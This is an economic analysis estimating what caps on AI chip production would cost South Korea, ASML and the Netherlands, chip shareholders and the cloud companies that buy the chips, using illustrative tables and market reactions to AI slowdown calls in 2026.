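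The effect on the budget was larger. National tax revenue fell by about 52 trillion won, or 13%, and corporate tax accounted for about 23 trillion won of the fall. The memory downturn and a weak property market both reduced receipts. SK Hynix and Samsung's chip division made large losses in 2023, and corporate tax receipts fell again in 2024 because companies pay much of their tax the year after they earn the profit. A government facing an AI chip cap could therefore expect the largest budget shortfall in the second year.

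A similar slump would do far more damage now. If chip exports fell by a quarter from November's level, South Korea would lose almost $190 billion of them a year, or about 8% of GDP, compared with less than 2% in the 2023 fall.

The effect on taxes would be larger too. SK Hynix's tax for the September quarter was about 21% of its pre-tax profit. At that rate, the losses in the table would reduce the two firms' taxes by about 13 trillion to 45 trillion won a year if AI chip output were halved, and by about 28 trillion to 81 trillion won if it stopped. The highest of these estimates exceeds the tax revenue the government lost from all taxpayers in 2023.

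In other ways South Korea is better prepared than in 2023, when memory makers had few long-term contracts. When a cap began, they would have a great deal of cash and hold customers' deposits. The government would be safer still if it treated part of its current tax revenue as temporary and saved it or used it to repay debt.

The memory boom could end even without a cap. A slump has followed every previous boom, and the contract price of a common flash memory chip fell from $30.60 in October to $28.20 in November, though DRAM prices were still rising. TrendForce expects DRAM prices to rise more slowly in the last quarter of 2026, partly because phone and PC makers can hardly afford to pay more. If memory prices would have halved by 2028 without a cap, much of the loss in these examples would have happened anyway. But SK Hynix expects the shortage to last until 2030, and if it is right, the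 cap would cause nearly all of the loss.

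## What would ASML and the Netherlands lose?

A freeze would let TSMC, SK Hynix and Samsung keep making as many AI chips as they do now, but ASML would lose a large part of its present sales. Chipmakers buy most of their machines to increase production. Under a freeze, they would mainly need machines to replace old ones.

### Why machine sales depend on growth

Chipmakers buy machines both to expand and to replace old ones. If they have 1,000 machines, expand by 20% a year and replace 5%, they buy 250 a year. Freezing chip production at its current level would cut purchases to the 50 replacements, a fall of 80%.

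Orders would slump even if chip output kept growing, but more slowly. If chipmakers expanded by 10% instead of 20%, they would buy 150 machines, 40% fewer. The fall is also steeper when machines last longer. If chipmakers replaced only 2% of their machines a year, a freeze would cut orders by 91%. Many of ASML's machines run for decades, so a 5% replacement rate may be too high.

If a cap halved output, chipmakers would have 500 machines too many. With 5% of machines wearing out each year, the surplus would take more than 13 years to disappear, so chipmakers would buy no machines during a three-year cap unless they found other uses for the spare ones.

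Something similar happened in the financial crisis. World chip sales fell by about 9% in 2009, while ASML's sales fell by nearly half. Sales at Applied Materials, the largest American maker of chip equipment, fell by almost 40%. Tight credit also discouraged investment that year, so the formula explains only part of the fall in equipment sales.

### How much of ASML's business depends on AI?

ASML's sales rose 55% to €11.66 billion in the quarter to 27 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *ASML Reports €11.66 Billion in Q3 Net Sales* (2026). Net income was €4.96 billion, and €3.29 billion of the sales came from servicing and upgrading installed machines (Nordqvist, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*, 2026).

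ASML expects sales of €44 billion to €45 billion in 2026. It expects income from service and upgrades to grow by about 50%, according to 金融界's *ASML三季度净销售额创单季新高，部分客户就2029至2030年设备采购表达意向* (2026), a Chinese account of the October earnings call. Service and upgrades would then bring in about €12 billion, and new machines about €32 billion. Memory makers would buy nearly half of these machines by value, since ASML (2026) said in July that its memory revenue would rise by 75% this year, from €8.4 billion.

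ASML does not say how many of its machines are used to make AI chips. This illustration assumes that €8 billion of the €32 billion pays for machines that make older kinds of chips, many of them in China, and €24 billion for machines that make advanced processors and memory. It also assumes that AI chips and their HBM use a quarter of advanced capacity, slightly less than AI's assumed share of TSMC's revenue and slightly more than HBM's assumed share of DRAM wafers.

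The next table shows what chipmakers would buy in a year for every 100 advanced machines they already have. Capacity for AI chips grows by 50% a year, the arbitrary rate used earlier, and capacity for other advanced chips by 10%. Chipmakers replace 5% of their machines and buy another 5% to move to finer processes, which need more printing steps per wafer.

| Machines per 100 in use | AI chips and HBM | Other advanced chips |
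|---|---|---|
| In use now | 25 | 75 |
| Bought for growth | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| Bought as replacements | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| Bought for finer processes | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| Total bought in a year | 15 | 15 |

AI therefore accounts for half of purchases, or €12 billion a year, although it uses only a quarter of the machines. Total growth is 20% a year, as in the simple example.

### The three caps

Under a freeze, ASML would lose sales of the 12.5 machines bought for AI growth, worth €10 billion a year. AI chipmakers would still replace machines and move to finer processes, unless governments also restricted research on better chips, as MIRI's draft treaty would.

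A halt would end all €12 billion of AI purchases and also reduce orders for other chips, because TSMC and the memory makers would have spare machines. Three years of 10% growth in other advanced chips would need about 25 extra machines. A halt would free that many, so chipmakers could expand for all three years without buying any. Halving AI output would free enough machines for about half of that growth.

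The table compares a year under each cap with 2026. It assumes that half of ASML's €12 billion in service and upgrade sales comes from upgrades, which fall in line with machine sales, and that ASML loses a little service work on idle machines. Gross margin falls from 56% to 53%, 51% and 50% under the three caps, because fixed costs take up a larger share of sales. Spending on research and administration stays at about €6.2 billion.

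| Billions of euros a year | 2026 | Freeze | Half | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New machines | 32 | 22 | 18 | 14 |
| Service and upgrades | 12 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Total sales | 44 | 32 | 27 | 22 |
| Operating profit | 18 | 11 | 8 | 5 |

A freeze would cut ASML's sales by 27% and a halt would cut them by half. Although a freeze is the milder option, stopping growth would still cost ASML more than half the sales it would lose in a halt.

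ASML would survive all three scenarios. A freeze would return it roughly to 2025, when it had sales of €32.7 billion and an operating profit of €11.3 billion, according to *Financial performance* in its annual report. Halving output would leave its sales slightly below those of 2024, when it was also profitable.

If AI capacity would have grown by only 20% a year without a freeze, the freeze would remove about €5 billion of ASML's machine sales instead of €10 billion. A cap on the number of chips would also hurt both ASML and TSMC less than a cap on computing power.

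The loss would be larger when measured against ASML's plans. The company can make about 65 standard EUV machines this year. ASML (2026) said in its July results that it plans to raise that capacity by 30% in 2027 and is looking into another 30% for 2028. If all machine sales grew at that pace, they would reach about €54 billion in 2028, and a freeze would cost ASML more than €30 billion that year.

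ASML could not make up for its lost sales with higher prices, though Nvidia might. A cap makes AI chips scarce, but it leaves chipmakers with enough machines or too many. ASML would collect scarcity rent only if it received production permits, which no proposal suggests.

Applied Materials would have a similar problem with growth and less power over prices than ASML, which has no competitor in EUV machines. Applied makes machines that add and remove thin layers of material, and its competitors Lam Research and Tokyo Electron would be looking for orders at the same time. Some of Applied's machines are used to stack HBM and would have few other uses after a halt.

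### Would the backlog protect ASML?

ASML no longer publishes quarterly orders. ASML (2026) reported €28.0 billion of orders in 2025 and a backlog of €38.8 billion at the end of that year. EUV machines made up €25.5 billion of the backlog, according to MarketBeat's *ASML Q4 2025 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript*. The whole backlog equals a little over a year of machine sales at the 2026 rate.

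It has probably grown since. By July, ASML had nearly all the EUV orders it needed for 2027 and many for 2028. Some customers have said they want to buy machines for 2029 and 2030, but ASML wants to assess total demand before accepting those orders.

A cap would make many of these orders pointless. Chips from a new production line go on sale more than a year after the machine arrives, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. A chipmaker that expected a freeze in January 2029 would have little use for an extra machine for AI chips delivered in 2028, and might try to cancel it well before the law took effect.

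ASML could hold customers to their contracts or keep their deposits. But like SK Hynix, it depends on a few large customers for future orders, so it would probably let TSMC delay delivery of a machine it could not use.

If the cap were temporary, some orders would come back. ASML's sales almost tripled in 2010, once chipmakers had started to expand again. Chipmakers might also install machines before a three-year freeze ended so that they could raise output on the first day after it. Under a permanent cap, ASML would have to shrink because chipmakers would mainly buy replacement machines.

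### What the loss of sales to China shows

ASML has never been allowed to sell EUV machines to China, and since 2023 the Dutch government has also required export licences for the more advanced models of its older deep-ultraviolet machines. China's share of ASML's machine sales fell from 41% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, according to ICTbusiness' *ASML Expects Orders to Surge in 2026*. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its total sales in 2026.

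ASML's sales to China hardly fell in euros. China bought about €8.9 billion of machines in 2024 and €8.1 billion in 2025, and 20% of this year's sales is again about €8.9 billion, a figure that includes service. China's share of sales fell mainly because sales elsewhere grew quickly.

Unusual circumstances also raised ASML's sales in China. ASML said it had "underserved" China before 2022, which left a backlog of orders, and sales rose sharply before the export rules became stricter, according to heise online. In its 2025 annual report, ASML describes its Chinese business as stronger than expected.

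ASML's experience with export controls is a poor guide to how it would cope with losing customers. The controls stopped it from selling its best machines to China while chipmakers elsewhere wanted more than it could make. Taiwan's share of machine sales doubled to 22% in 2025, and ASML attributes most of the growth in its sales of machines for making processors to demand for AI. Under a worldwide cap, the customers that took China's place would cut their orders.

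ASML could lose more if China refused to join the agreement. Chinese factories can make AI chips with deep-ultraviolet machines, though less efficiently, so members would have a strong reason to stop ASML from selling or servicing those machines in China. That could cost ASML up to €9 billion a year. A freeze could then cost it €21 billion a year instead of €12 billion, about as much as a halt would cost if China joined.

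### A large company in a varied economy

ASML is Europe's most valuable listed company, according to the Austrian report *ASML erzielt Rekordumsatz im dritten Quartal* (trend, 2026). But the Dutch economy depends on ASML much less than Taiwan's does on TSMC. Dutch exports of goods and services are worth roughly €1 trillion a year, and ASML's sales equal at most about 4% of that. The country also exports food, chemicals, fuel and business services, which a cap would not affect.

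This estimate of the effect on GDP assumes that the Dutch economy produces about €1.2 trillion a year and that ASML earns all its profit in the Netherlands. A freeze, a halving and a halt would reduce ASML's operating profit by about €7 billion, €10 billion and €13 billion respectively. ASML would also spend €5 billion, €7 billion and €9 billion less on production. The totals below assume that 40% of that spending would have gone to Dutch suppliers and workers.

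| Yearly loss compared with 2026 | Freeze | Half | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billions of euros | 9 | 13 | 17 |
| Share of Dutch GDP | 0.8% | 1.1% | 1.4% |

The Netherlands would lose much less from a halt than Taiwan or South Korea would in the earlier examples. But even a freeze, which would leave TSMC's present sales unchanged, would reduce the Netherlands' present output somewhat. This loss would roughly cancel the growth in ASML's profit since 2025.

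The estimate probably overstates the harm to Dutch residents, because ASML has factories in the United States, its Dutch suppliers buy parts abroad, and foreign investors own most of its shares. But the estimate leaves out two smaller Dutch equipment makers, ASM International and Besi. Besi makes machines that join chips in packages, so a cap would hurt it too.

ASML paid €2.0 billion in income tax in 2025, some of it to other countries. At the 17% rate it expected for 2026, the three caps would reduce its tax by about €1.2 billion, €1.7 billion and €2.2 billion a year. The Dutch state collects several hundred billion euros a year and could cover the loss without much difficulty.

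Dutch research is more exposed. ASML spent €4.7 billion on research and development in 2025. The Netherlands spends a little over 2% of its GDP on research, or about €26 billion on the assumed GDP, so ASML could account for up to 18% of the total, though the true share is lower because some of its laboratories are abroad. ASML could afford to keep its engineers under any of the caps, since the profits in the table are calculated after research spending. It would have less reason to keep them if governments also banned finer chips.

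ASML also has a large weight in the AEX, Amsterdam's main share index. Euronext, which runs the index, limits each company to 15% when it reviews the weights. At a 15% weight, a fall of a third in ASML's shares would directly take about 5% off the index. ASML fell with other chip shares on 14 September 2026, after AI executives called for a slowdown. Dutch households would lose less than Taiwanese ones, because Dutch pension funds invest worldwide.

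### Eindhoven and the German suppliers

ASML has more than 44,000 employees worldwide, according to its *Strategic report*. If half of them work in the Netherlands, they hold about 0.2% of Dutch jobs but perhaps 5% of jobs around Eindhoven, near ASML's headquarters in Veldhoven. Local suppliers such as VDL, which builds parts of ASML's machines, would lose work too.

A freeze would not necessarily cause mass redundancies, because ASML needed about as many people to produce its 2025 sales as it employs now. But it would leave little work for anyone hired since then to expand production. Employment at ASML doesn't always rise and fall with orders. In January 2026, the company announced about 1,700 job cuts, mostly in the Netherlands and mainly among managers, on the same day it reported record orders.

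The Dutch government has already committed large sums on the assumption that ASML will grow. In 2024 it announced Project Beethoven, a €2.5 billion package for housing, transport, the power grid and technical education around Eindhoven. ASML had complained about business conditions in the Netherlands, and ministers feared it would expand abroad. ASML has since planned a second campus near Eindhoven's airport, with room for about 20,000 workers.

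Much of the public spending would still be useful under a cap. ASML acknowledges that its growth has made affordable housing harder to find, so people would still rent the new homes even if it stopped hiring. Power connections and training designed for ASML's expansion would be harder to use elsewhere. The new campus would be the most obvious waste, although ASML could delay the parts it had not yet built.

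German suppliers would bear some of the loss. Zeiss makes mirrors in Oberkochen for ASML's EUV machines, and Trumpf makes the lasers near Stuttgart. Both companies have other businesses, but only ASML buys EUV mirrors. ASML would also share the losses of Zeiss's chip-equipment division, because it owns almost a quarter of it. ASML earned €217 million from such holdings in 2025.

The machine-demand formula also applies to these suppliers' own purchases. Zeiss, for example, buys polishing and measuring equipment mainly to increase the number of mirrors it makes each year. ASML's managers say the hardest part of expanding is getting the whole supply chain to raise output together, so the company is asking its 5,100 suppliers to invest before it sells the extra machines. A freeze in 2028 would reach many of them just after they had paid for new workshops, and a family firm with one large customer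 has far less cash than ASML to last until orders recover.

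## How far would share prices fall?

A freeze could make Nvidia's shares much cheaper even if its profit stayed at today's level. The share price reflects all the profit investors expect the company to earn in future, including growth that a freeze would prevent.

Expected growth can add a great deal to a firm's market value (its share price times its number of shares). On 27 August 2026 Nvidia's shares rose by 8.74% after it forecast that revenue would grow by about 70% in fiscal 2028, according to 第一财经's *"AI减速论"砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元* (2026), a Chinese business news report. The rise added $441.5 billion to Nvidia's market value, though some of it may have been a response to the quarterly results released with the forecast.

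### Growth delayed or growth lost

Investors value a profit less the longer they have to wait for it. If they require a return of 10% a year (the discount rate), a profit of 110 next year is worth 100 today. A company's value is the sum of its future profits, each discounted in this way.

Suppose a company earns 100 this year, and investors expect its profit to grow by 40% a year for three years and by 4% a year after that. At a discount rate of 10%, the profits of the next three years are worth about 495 today. Profit in the fourth year is about 285. At the end of the third year, the profits from the fourth year onward are worth 285 divided by 0.06, the discount rate minus the growth rate. Discounted to today, they are worth about 3,573, so the company is worth about 4,069.

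The table shows what happens if a cap begins now and lasts three years.

| Case | Profit in years 1 to 3 | Profit in years 4 to 6 | Value today | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 140, 196, 274 | 285, 297, 309 | 4,069 | |
| Freeze, growth delayed | 100, 100, 100 | 140, 196, 274 | 3,306 | −19% |
| Halt, growth delayed | 0, 0, 0 | 140, 196, 274 | 3,057 | −25% |
| Freeze, growth lost | 100, 100, 100 | 104, 108, 112 | 1,551 | −62% |

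Profit never falls below today's level in either freeze, but the company loses up to 62% of its value. It loses less if the freeze ends on time and growth follows than if the growth never comes, because only 12% of its original value came from the first three years. The results don't depend much on the discount rate. At 15%, the company would lose 24% of its value if growth follows the freeze and 61% if it never comes.

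Shareholders would therefore care more about what followed the cap than about how strict it was. If they thought the growth had an even chance of returning, the shares would fall by about 40%. One option Finke considers is a fixed term ending in a vote on whether to extend the agreement. Chip shares would then rise and fall with the expected result of the vote, perhaps for years beforehand.

The fall in a company's market value and its lost profits are the same loss measured in two ways. An estimate of the total cost of a cap should include only one of them.

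Nvidia's shares are cheaper relative to its profit than those of the example company, which is worth 41 times its yearly profit. In mid-September Nvidia was worth $5.08 trillion, or about 19 times its yearly profit at the October quarter's rate. On the example's assumptions, a company that doesn't grow for three years and then grows 4% a year is worth 15.5 times its profit, so Nvidia would lose only about 20% of its value if its growth fell to that level.

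That figure may be too low. Investors may expect Nvidia's profit to jump and then fall back when the AI boom ends. In that case, a freeze during the boom would remove profits that Nvidia could not make up later. Higher chip prices would reduce the loss if Nvidia held the permits and could keep the extra revenue.

### The slowdown calls of September 2026

No government has announced a cap on AI chip production, so there is no direct evidence of how share prices would respond. The closest evidence is the market's reaction to a call for slower AI development.

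On Saturday 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the maker of Claude, published an essay urging AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He also asked for outside evaluations, shared safety standards and international rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed.

On Monday 14 September, the first trading day after the essay, Nvidia's shares closed down 3.36%, a loss of $177 billion in market value. Most other large chip companies fell further. The table compares each share with its local market index.

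| Share | Change on 14 September | Market index | Difference, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −3.36% | Nasdaq Composite, −0.56% | −2.8 |
| TSMC, in New York | −3.52% | Nasdaq Composite, −0.56% | −3.0 |
| AMD | −4.40% | Nasdaq Composite, −0.56% | −3.8 |
| Broadcom | −4.77% | Nasdaq Composite, −0.56% | −4.2 |
| Micron | −5.25% | Nasdaq Composite, −0.56% | −4.7 |
| ASML, in New York | −7.25% | Nasdaq Composite, −0.56% | −6.7 |
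| Samsung | −4.05% | KOSPI, −3.26% | −0.8 |
| SK Hynix | −6.35% | KOSPI, −3.26% | −3.1 |
| TSMC, in Taipei | −1.24% | Taiwan index, −0.70% | −0.5 |

The Korean figures come from *KOSPI falls below 6,700 on AI growth, oil, rate concerns* (Lee, 2026), TSMC's New York price from *科技巨擘籲放緩發展AI！ 美股費半重挫近6%、台積電ADR跌3.52％* (張, 2026), and the Taipei figures from *台股收跌322點成交量刷今年第3低 台積電跌30元至2380* (陳, 2026). 第一财经 reported the rest.

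The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chip companies listed in the United States, fell 5.86%, according to SETN's *AI安全疑慮升溫、油價突破100美元！美股4大指數收黑 台積電ADR跌3.5%*. Some of the largest falls were among European suppliers. Soitec, which makes specialised wafers, lost 12.58%, and Aixtron, which makes equipment for chip factories, lost 11.24%.

Roytburg (2026) reported in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* that neoclouds also fell that morning, while several hyperscalers rose because slower development might let them spend less on data centres. Shares in Nebius, a neocloud that competes with CoreWeave, recovered strongly two days later but were still 21% lower than a month before, according to *Nebius Is Still Down 21% in a Month* (Moadel, 2026). Most of that month came before Amodei's essay.

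### From a price fall to a probability

An event study estimates how much of a share's movement was due to a piece of news. The simplest version subtracts the whole market's movement, assuming the share would otherwise have matched it. Subtracting the Nasdaq's 0.56% fall from Nvidia's leaves about 2.8 percentage points.

Most event studies also allow for how strongly a share usually responds to the market. If Nvidia normally moved 1.5 times as much as the Nasdaq, the expected fall would be 0.84% and the unexplained part about 2.5 percentage points. Researchers then check whether this unexplained fall is large compared with the share's unexplained movements on ordinary days.

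If investors think a cap would halve Nvidia's value, each extra percentage point in the chance of a cap should lower the share price by about half a percent. The unexplained fall of 2.8% would then mean that investors' estimate of that chance had risen by almost six points, for example from 4% to 10%. This calculation gives only the change, because the price before the weekend already included whatever chance investors saw then.

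The implied rise depends heavily on the assumed loss. If a cap would only delay growth and lower Nvidia's value by 19%, the same fall would imply a rise of about 15 points. If the growth would be lost and the value would drop by 62%, it would imply a rise of four to five points.

Comparing companies avoids some of this guesswork. The chance of a slowdown is the same for ASML as for Nvidia, so a difference between their falls mainly reflects how much each would lose from one. ASML's unexplained fall was 2.4 times as large as Nvidia's. Investors evidently thought that slower AI development would hurt ASML far more, which fits the fact that orders for its machines depend on the growth of chip production.

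The Korean figures are harder to use. Samsung and SK Hynix make up so much of the KOSPI that their own losses pulled it down, so subtracting the index also removes part of the effect being measured. Subtracting the Nasdaq instead raises Samsung's unexplained fall from 0.8 to 3.5 points and SK Hynix's from 3.1 to 5.8, but it leaves in any bad news that affected Korean shares alone. TSMC's fall in New York is a better measure than its fall in Taipei, where trading ended before American investors had responded.

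### Were investors worried about a cap?

Several other things could have lowered share prices on 14 September. Brent crude rose by 1% to $105.68 a barrel. The yield on ten-year US government bonds briefly passed 5%, its highest level since October 2023, according to 張. Higher yields usually raise the return investors require from shares. In the example above, raising the discount rate from 10% to 10.1% would lower the company's value by 1.7%.

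Interest rates probably explain more of the fall in Seoul than of the fall in New York. After new American inflation figures, the market's estimate of the chance of a Federal Reserve rate rise in September jumped from about 60% to 87%, according to *코스피 '6700선' 붕괴⋯AI 속도조절론·美 금리 '겹악재'* (성, 2026). American investors could respond to those figures on the Friday, when US shares rose, but the Korean market had already closed. On Monday, Korean investors therefore had both the inflation figures and Amodei's essay to consider.

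Oil and interest rates cannot easily explain why American chip shares fell so much further than the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, which lost only 0.48%. The essay is the most likely reason investors became gloomier about chips in particular.

That does not mean they expected a cap. Neither Amodei nor Altman had proposed one, and President Trump had rejected a slowdown. *Memory Stocks Lead AI Selloff* (Moadel, 2026) reports that no hyperscaler had reduced its spending and cites Bernstein's Madison Rezaei, who wrote that the essay was not a call to cut capital spending or stop training models. Investors were more likely worried that AI companies would voluntarily order fewer chips. If so, the increase of six points is far too high an estimate for a cap.

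Nvidia could not raise its prices to make up for a voluntary slowdown, as it might under a cap. An investor could reasonably sell Nvidia shares on news of a slowdown and keep them on news of a freeze, especially if Nvidia received free permits. ASML would lose orders under either a slowdown or a freeze.

Nvidia's shares began to fall before the essay. They fell by 8.32% over the five trading days ending on 14 September, so they had already lost about 5% in the previous four. Several AI researchers, including one who resigned from Anthropic, had recently given public warnings, and investors might have begun to sell in response. An event study that covers only Monday would leave out that earlier selling. But counting the whole week would be just as risky, since the earlier fall may have had nothing to do with AI safety.

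Many analysts expected demand for chips to hold up. Before trading began, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's AI Warning May Weigh on Chips, But Trade Seen Intact* (2026) reported that market watchers thought the long-term effect would probably be limited. Billy Leung, a strategist at the fund company Global X, said that an agreement among three chief executives would not change spending on chips and power. Gary Tan, a fund manager at Allspring, doubted that the rest of the industry would accept its current ranking and slow down. 证券时报's *深夜全线跳水，AI芯片重大变数，后市怎么走* (2026), which drew on Bloomberg's reporting, quoted both of them.

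Gil Luria of the investment bank D.A. Davidson thought a real slowdown would badly hurt companies that sell AI infrastructure, but he told Roytburg that AI companies were not slowing down until they announced a halt to training.

These opinions are compatible with a fall of about 3%. If Nvidia's shares had a 6% chance of losing half their value, the expected loss would be 3%, but an analyst who said that nothing would happen would still have a 94% chance of being right.

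### Recovery and a larger fall

Samsung and SK Hynix edged up in early trading the next morning, according to *삼성전자·SK하이닉스 'AI 속도조절론' 비껴가나⋯코스피 약보합* (윤, 2026). Taiwan's market lost another 0.77%, and dealers there still blamed the calls for a slowdown, Focus Taiwan reported. By 28 September the KOSPI was 3% above its 14 September close. The Nasdaq Composite reached a record on 6 October.

The recovery suggests that investors soon stopped worrying about a slowdown, or found other reasons to buy. It also shows that a single day's price change is limited evidence. Samsung's shares fell by 5.43% on 28 September, more than on 14 September, amid rising American bond yields and worries about the AI supply chain, according to *KOSPI falls below 7,000 as chip heavyweights slide after Chuseok* (Jun, 2026).

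AI shares then fell much further without any new threat of a cap. CoreWeave and Nebius lost about half their value in the month to early November, according to *AI Cloud Crash Puts CoreWeave and Nebius on Sale* (Thoelcke, 2026). By 16 November the Nasdaq was more than 10% below its record. Nvidia fell by 4.2% that day after Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive (*Wall Street slumps on AI jitters ahead of Nvidia results, Anthropic IPO*, Reuters, 2026). The Nasdaq fell by 2.3%, so Nvidia fell by only 1.9 percentage points more than the index, a smaller gap than on 14 September.

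If governments had announced a cap in early October, many shareholders would have blamed it for all these losses. An event study would help to separate the effect of the announcement from that of other news, but only over a few days, because more news affects the price over longer periods. A shareholder's claim that a cap had halved the value of CoreWeave over several months would be very hard to prove or disprove.

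### Export controls and DeepSeek

Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that when Chinese companies became subject to export controls, their American suppliers' shares fell relative to the market. The suppliers later became less profitable and received less bank credit. This is better evidence than the September sell-off because the restrictions were real and averaging over many suppliers reduces the effect of unrelated news about any one of them. The later fall in profits also suggests that investors had not simply panicked.

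The suppliers could still sell to other customers, as Nvidia could after the H20 restriction. A worldwide cap would probably lower Nvidia's shares by more, unless higher chip prices made up for the lost sales.

Nvidia's largest recent fall was on 27 January 2025, when its shares lost about 17%, or nearly $600 billion of market value. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that seemed to rival the best American ones while using far less computing power, and investors feared that AI companies would need fewer chips. Nvidia fell about 14 percentage points more than the Nasdaq, which lost about 3% that day. That gap was five times as large as the one in September 2026.

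The fear proved wrong, at least for the next year, when Nvidia's revenue rose by 65%. Investors can therefore misjudge a threat to chip sales. Shares can recover from a false alarm about demand as orders keep coming, but a fall caused by a binding cap would be less likely to reverse before the cap ended.

### AI shares as insurance

Investors may also value AI shares as insurance, separately from their average profits. Someone who expects AI to threaten their job might buy Nvidia shares because the shares would pay well if that happened. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models this motive. Chen is an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, and AI agents wrote most of the paper from his outline.

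In the model, a "singularity", or sudden leap in AI, has a small chance of happening each year. It raises the economy's total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share, so the household consumes 25% less. Dividends from AI companies rise to 3.2 times their previous level, while those from other companies rise by 20%. Because the household is poorer, an extra dollar is worth more to it than before, about 3.2 times as much under the paper's assumed aversion to risk.

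Households are therefore willing to pay more for AI shares in advance. The table shows the price of each kind of share as a multiple of its yearly dividend, assuming a singularity never causes human extinction.

| Yearly chance of a singularity | AI shares | Other shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 |

If a permanent cap reduced the yearly chance from 1% to 0.5%, AI shares would fall by 42% and other shares by 17%, even if dividends in ordinary years stayed the same. A three-year cap would have a smaller effect, because the chance would return to its old level afterwards.

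Part of such a fall would not be a real loss to a household that held the shares as insurance against harm from AI, because the cap would also reduce that risk. The total fall in market value would then overstate the harm done by the cap. A pension fund for people who had already retired might count the whole fall as a loss, since AI could not take their jobs.

The possibility of extinction makes AI shares less valuable as insurance, because investors who die can't use the dividends. With a 1% yearly chance of a singularity, AI shares would trade at 20.5 times their dividends instead of 26.5 if a fifth of singularities caused extinction.

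Nobody knows how much this motive affects share prices. According to the paper, Nasdaq shares have risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but partly because their earnings grew faster. The results also depend on assumptions about the singularity that can't be checked. Chen warns that one of the paper's propositions is wrong as written, but it concerns whether households would try to block AI and does not affect the figures in the table. The fall in chip shares in September fits the insurance argument and an ordinary fear of lower profits equally well.

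The premium on Nvidia's shares also depends on what else investors can buy. In the model, households pay extra for listed AI companies because they cannot own the private ones that might displace them. If they could buy shares in all AI companies, most of the premium would disappear. Anthropic's shares were trading by late November 2026, according to CNA's *Nvidia, Anthropic end sharply lower as AI selloff resumes* (2026). As more AI developers go public, investors who want this kind of insurance will need Nvidia less, so a cap would remove a smaller premium from its share price.

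## Would the companies that buy the chips lose or gain?

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta plan capital spending of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, much of it for AI chips and the data centres that hold them (Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026). If a cap stopped them from spending this money, they would have more cash, at least for a while.

Gil Luria told Roytburg that if AI progress slowed, hyperscalers would stop building data centres and "just digest what they have". Their revenue could keep rising while their spending fell. Luria compared this with Amazon after the pandemic, when it built fewer warehouses and its cash flow surged.

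Free cash flow is the cash a company earns from its operations minus its capital spending. Amazon's rose from −$11.6 billion in 2022 to $36.8 billion in 2023, but lower capital spending accounted for only about $10 billion of the improvement. Most of the rest came from operations, as Amazon made better use of warehouses it already had.

Amazon's data centres have much less spare capacity. *Amazon earnings preview* (Bishop, 2026) reports that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has its capacity booked for this year and most of next. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) quotes Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, as saying customers are "gobbling up" new capacity almost as fast as Amazon installs it. If AWS stopped adding chips, it could grow only by raising prices or using its chips more efficiently.

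| Quarter to September 2026, billions of dollars | Amazon | Microsoft | Alphabet | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | 78.7 | 45.2 | 51.4 | 34.9 |
| Planned for all of 2026 | 220 | 170 | 195–205 | 135–145 |
| Cloud revenue | 46.0 | 33.2 | 30.7 | none comparable |
| Cloud growth in a year | 39% | 48% | 103% | |
| Order backlog | 578 | 677 | 561 | |
| Free cash flow | −33.5 | 18.6 | −9.1 | −2.1 |

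The backlogs are signed contracts for future services, and the figures come from *AWS vs Azure vs Google Cloud* (Sean, 2026). Microsoft's backlog includes office software. The free cash flow figures come from 第一财经, which also reports that S&P Global Ratings expects free cash flow to be negative at six of the largest AI spenders in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029. For the four companies in the table, Fitzgerald puts free cash flow over the past 12 months at $62 billion, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

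### Amazon's cash flow under a freeze and a halt

Amazon (2026) reported $168 billion of cash from operations in the year to September and free cash flow of −$42 billion. The next table is an illustration of what might happen in 2027. It rests on these assumptions:

- AI servers take $80 billion of this year's $220 billion budget, their data centres take $50 billion, and everything else, including warehouses and satellites, takes $90 billion.
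- Without a cap, Amazon spends $300 billion in 2027, in line with Fitzgerald's forecast of $1 trillion for the four companies. AWS revenue, now $184 billion a year, grows by 40%, as Jassy expects.
- Under a freeze, Amazon installs as many chips as in the past year, so AWS again adds about $52 billion of revenue. Under a halt, it adds none.
- Amazon keeps 60% of any extra AWS revenue as cash, and its retail business doesn't change.

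| Billions of dollars, 2027 | No cap | Freeze | Freeze, AI servers cost 27% more | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | 212 | 199 | 199 | 168 |
| Capital spending | 300 | 220 | 242 | 90 |
| Free cash flow | −88 | −21 | −43 | 78 |

The 27% price rise comes from the Nvidia example. Luria's argument works well for a halt, which would turn a large cash outflow into a large inflow, but less well for a freeze, because Amazon would still buy as many chips as it does now and spend more than it earned.

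More cash in 2027 doesn't necessarily make Amazon better off, because cancelling a profitable investment also raises cash flow at first. If AWS grew by 40% a year without a cap, its yearly revenue would reach $361 billion by the end of 2028. It would reach about $288 billion under a freeze and stay at $184 billion under a halt. At its current operating margin of 39%, AWS would earn $28 billion a year less under the freeze than without a cap, and $68 billion less under the halt.

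Higher cloud prices could make up for this. If the price elasticity of demand is 1, AWS would earn as much revenue as it would without a cap. Under a halt, it would have to charge almost twice as much by the end of 2028 to do so. Amazon would then receive the revenue of a much larger business without paying for the extra chips.

But AWS could not raise all its prices at once. Its contracts have an average of 6.1 years left, and many probably limit price increases. Governments that had just imposed a cap might also object to cloud companies doubling their prices.

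### Is the race destroying capital?

Albert Wenger argues in Continuations that every AI company would benefit if they all slowed down together, though none can slow down alone without losing ground. He says businesses need years to absorb what current models can do, so further spending brings diminishing returns. He expects share prices to fall, but prefers a fall now to a worse one after companies have borrowed more.

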